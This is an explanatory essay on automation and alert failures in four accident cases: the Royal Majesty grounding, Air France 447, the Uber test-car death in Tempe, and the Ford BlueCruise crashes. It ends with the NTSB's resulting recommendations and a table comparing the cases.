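On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed route and used positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the NTSB later found, the cable to the GPS antenna separated. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. Dead reckoning cannot measure sideways drift, so the autopilot no longer corrected for it.

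Wind and sea pushed the ship off its route until the next evening, when it ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), it was then about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The grounding injured nobody, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The crew had plenty of time to notice the error. According to an early NTSB letter, the ship ran aground more than 32 hours after departure, so it had sailed on estimated positions for at least 31 hours, drifting off course by only about half a mile an hour. It also carried a Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio stations on land. After the grounding, a plot of the Loran-C data showed the true position, according to Professional Mariner. The same check on the first evening would probably have revealed an error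 of a few miles.

The GPS receiver had detected its own failure and marked its data as invalid, but nobody had programmed the autopilot to check for this. The Royal Gazette's *A loose wire led to Majesty grounding* mentions that the autopilot had an alarm for discrepancies. The alarm did not go off because the receiver and the autopilot were now both estimating the position from the same heading and speed, so their estimates agreed.

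BoatTEST's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty*, a weaker source than the official documents, describes two indications of the fault: a brief alarm that nobody noticed as the ship cleared the harbour, and a small "DR" on the display. The alarm stopped within moments, although the fault lasted for more than a day. An alert for a lasting fault should continue, or at least return, until someone acknowledges it.

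The officers also disregarded evidence that did not come from instruments. Shortly before the grounding, the second officer acknowledged a lookout's report of "blue and white water dead ahead" but did nothing.

The NTSB named inadequate international standards for training officers on ships with electronic navigation, and for designing and testing integrated bridge systems, as contributing factors. It also issued an urgent advisory asking ship operators to review the design of their bridge systems. At least 200 other vessels had the same bridge system.

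### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The captain had left two copilots at the controls (AINonline, *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report*, 2012).

The *Final Report* (2012) of the French accident investigation bureau, BEA, describes what followed. The speed readings temporarily disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The copilots then made control inputs that destabilised the flight path. They did not connect the lost airspeed readings with the procedure for them, and they were late to recognise that the aircraft had left its path. It fell into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, killing all 228 people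 on board.

The aircraft's computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed and disconnected the autopilot, but no message in the cockpit clearly named the disagreement. The pilots could tell that the autopilot had disconnected, but they had to work out why themselves. The checklist for unreliable airspeed is useful only after pilots have identified that cause.

Neither copilot called for that checklist, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Neither had practised the checklist or manual flying at high altitude. Practising predictable emergencies might not have been enough, because the Boeing 747 pilots struggled when familiar emergencies surprised them.

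A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The warning then stopped because the measured speed had fallen too low for the computers to treat as valid, and it came back when the nose dropped and the speed rose. For part of the descent, the warning was therefore silent because the stall had deepened.

This chain of events could have been prevented. Airbus and Air France already knew that the pitot tubes could ice up and had begun to modify their aircraft, but not yet this one. EASA had recognised how severe such events could be but had decided not to require the modification. It made the change mandatory after the crash. The French accident investigation bureau recommended regular practice in manual flying and stall recovery at high altitude.

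### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

Uber's system first detected Herzberg about 6 s before the impact, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uber Scalded for ‘Outrageous Safety Lapses’ in 2018 Pedestrian Death* (2019) reports. But it could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, or predict her path. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system did not classify her as a bicycle moving into the car's path until 1.2 s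 before impact.

Uber had programmed the system to wait another second before braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver therefore got an audible alert about 0.2 s before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). METRO Magazine reports that Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was in control, which removed an independent check.

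The road was dry and lit, so a monitor of road and weather conditions would not have triggered an alert. The constantly changing classification was a sign that the output was unreliable, but it triggered no alert either. If it had triggered one 6 s before impact, with the car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), a driver who reacted in 1.5 s and braked at 7 m/s² would have stopped about 60 m short of Herzberg. With an alert 1.2 s before impact, the same driver would not have reached the brake in time. Alerts based on changing classifications could also have produced false alarms, because the classification of harmless objects may have kept changing too.

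Without a usable alert, the safety driver was the only remaining safeguard, and she was watching a video on a mobile device. The NTSB found that her failure to monitor the road was the immediate cause of the crash and that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed, according to METRO Magazine. Uber barred safety drivers from using phones, but its managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether drivers complied. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of safety drivers in each car to one, according to Fortune (2019). The unit running the tests had neither a separate safety division nor a formal safety plan.

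IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* counts 37 previous crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode over about 18 months. Most were minor, but in one the safety driver had to take control to avoid a head-on collision. Arizona's authorities had collected no safety information from the companies testing there.

The board recommended that states require test companies to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators, according to The Nation Thailand. It also recommended that NHTSA check whether companies monitor their operators adequately. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than 4 s before the impact.

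### Ford BlueCruise, 2024

BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways, while a camera checks that they are looking at the road. In early 2024, about a week apart, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with hands-free BlueCruise engaged hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

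In San Antonio, a car travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane. In Philadelphia, a car travelling at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) through roadworks with a 45 mph limit hit a Hyundai Elantra whose driver had stopped to help a broken-down Toyota.

| Time before impact | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| 29 s and 26 s | Alert to look at the road (29 s) | Alert to look at the road (26 s) |
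| 12 s | Honda comes into view | |
| 8 s | Second alert to look at the road | |
| 5 s | Driver is glancing between the navigation screen and the road | Elantra could come into view, if no other car hides it |
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | No sensor data recorded | Sensors track a car that has just swerved around the Elantra |
| 0.4 s | No sensor data recorded | Sensors report a stationary vehicle, with confidence 0 out of 5 |
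| Last 0.2 s | No sensor data recorded | System requests a collision warning, which the driver may not have received |

Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph (105 km/h), because the system can misidentify signs and bridges as stopped cars and brake needlessly. Yet BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, works at up to 80 mph. The owner's manual contains general warnings about cruise control but does not mention the 65 mph cutoff, so even a driver who had read it carefully could expect the car to slow for a stopped vehicle.

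Automatic emergency braking was a separate system that would brake only when the combined radar and camera data gave a confidence of 5 out of 5. In Philadelphia the recorded confidence was 0 throughout the last 2 s, even with the Elantra 15 m ahead. Ford told investigators that, at high speed in the dark, it would not expect systems of this generation to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle.

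Ford could foresee this silent failure. A monitor could detect the condition just by comparing the car's speed with 65 mph, but its alert would be on for most of an ordinary motorway journey and drivers would soon ignore it. A lower maximum speed for hands-free driving makes more sense. The NTSB recommended that the US Department of Transportation issue guidelines that tie a system's maximum speed to its capabilities.

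The driver-monitoring camera gave an alert after the driver had looked away for 5 s, but a 0.2 s glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 s, glance up for 0.2 s and repeat this indefinitely without getting an alert, while watching the road only 4 per cent of the time.

In the last 5 s before the crash, the San Antonio driver looked at the road for a total of 0.4 s according to one passage of the board's report and about 1 s according to another. The system still classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The Philadelphia driver appeared to be holding a phone in line with the road, and the system classed her as attentive with high confidence. Because the system confidently misclassified both drivers, it issued no alert in either case.

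The San Antonio crash also shows that an alert can come early enough and still not help. Eight seconds before impact, the car was about 270 m from the Honda, which was already in view. A driver who looked up and kept looking, reacted in 1.5 s and braked at 7 m/s² would have stopped in about 130 m. But the alert was only a prompt to look at the road, and a short glance was enough to end it.

In Philadelphia, speeding left the driver at most about 5 s to see the Elantra, compared with nearly 8 s at the 45 mph limit. Ford's speed-limit feature lets drivers set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. The car's map still listed the limit on that stretch as 55 mph, so the feature would have allowed 75 mph. The car did not record whether the feature was on.

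The board attributed both drivers' distraction partly to overreliance on the automation. This is plausible but less certain than the timings, and there is stronger evidence that Ford's design permitted their inattention than that it caused it. The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station, which can distract someone in any car. The Philadelphia driver was speeding and had an estimated blood alcohol level of about twice the legal limit, so she would have been dangerous without BlueCruise too.

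### The response to the BlueCruise findings

The NTSB issued six new recommendations in March 2026. It asked Ford to make its driver monitoring detect repeated short distractions and phones held in the driver's line of sight, and to make BlueCruise restrict speeding and require automatic emergency braking to be on. It asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring, recording of data from Level 2 systems, and automatic notification of crashes to manufacturers. The sixth recommendation concerns guidelines from the Department of Transportation.

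Neither Ford nor the regulators have to follow these recommendations. Ford promised to give them "serious consideration" and stressed that investigators had found no equipment failures in BlueCruise (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). NHTSA's defects office opened its own investigation, WardsAuto reports. The criminal case against the Philadelphia driver was still pending in March, with no trial date, according to Newsday.

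The board has had little success with earlier recommendations. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida, it asked for standard data from cars with automated controls. By 2020 it had rated the government's response unacceptable, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a planned step towards requiring the data.

A separate rule may do more. From September 2029, it will require most new cars in the US to brake automatically to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), including at night, and at least to begin braking at up to about 90 mph. The board calculated that if the San Antonio car had braked at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. The estimated risk of serious or fatal injury would have fallen from 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

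### Cases chosen by their outcome

Investigators looked into these events because they ended badly, and chance affected which ones they heard about. The board learned of the Philadelphia crash when a police officer asked one of its investigators about BlueCruise. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an online forum. Tesla, whose cars usually transmit crash data automatically, submitted about 85 per cent of all Level 2 crash reports to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025. The board concluded that such crashes are probably under-reported.

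As with the Tesla crashes, there is no count of the alerts that worked. A bad response also does not always end in an accident. Before 2009, other airline crews had lost their airspeed readings because of ice, failed to apply the procedure and landed safely.

Hindsight also makes the right action look more obvious than it was. The board concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the Honda, and the driver of a Chevrolet had avoided it shortly before the crash. But people expect clear lanes on a quiet motorway at night. In a laboratory study the board cites, people watching brief driving clips missed 57 per cent of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1 per cent of the clips contained one.

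### The cases compared

The times below run from the first event at which the system or operator could have detected the problem.

| Case | Time available | What the system had detected | What reached the operator | Training or instructions | Where the chain broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Royal Majesty* | At least 31 hours | Loss of the satellite signal | A brief alarm and a small "DR" | Inadequate international standards for training officers | The alert did not last, and nobody checked the position independently |
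| Air France 447 | Under 4.5 minutes | Disagreement between speed readings | Disconnection of the autopilot, without a clear message about the cause | A procedure existed, but the copilots had not practised it at high altitude | The crew did not recognise the problem or start the procedure |
| Tempe | About 6 s | An object that it could not classify | An audible alert about 0.2 s before impact | Watch the road and intervene | The alert came too late, and the safety driver was not watching |
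| San Antonio | About 12 s | Driver looking away; no recorded detection of the Honda | Two alerts to look at the road, but none about the Honda | Watch the road at all times; no mention of the 65 mph rule | The car did not respond to the Honda, and a brief glance ended the alert |
| Philadelphia | At most about 5 s | Driver looking away earlier; the Elantra only 0.4 s before impact | One alert to look at the road, and possibly a collision warning at impact | The same manual; the driver's experience with BlueCruise is unknown | The car detected the Elantra too late, and the camera classed the driver as attentive |
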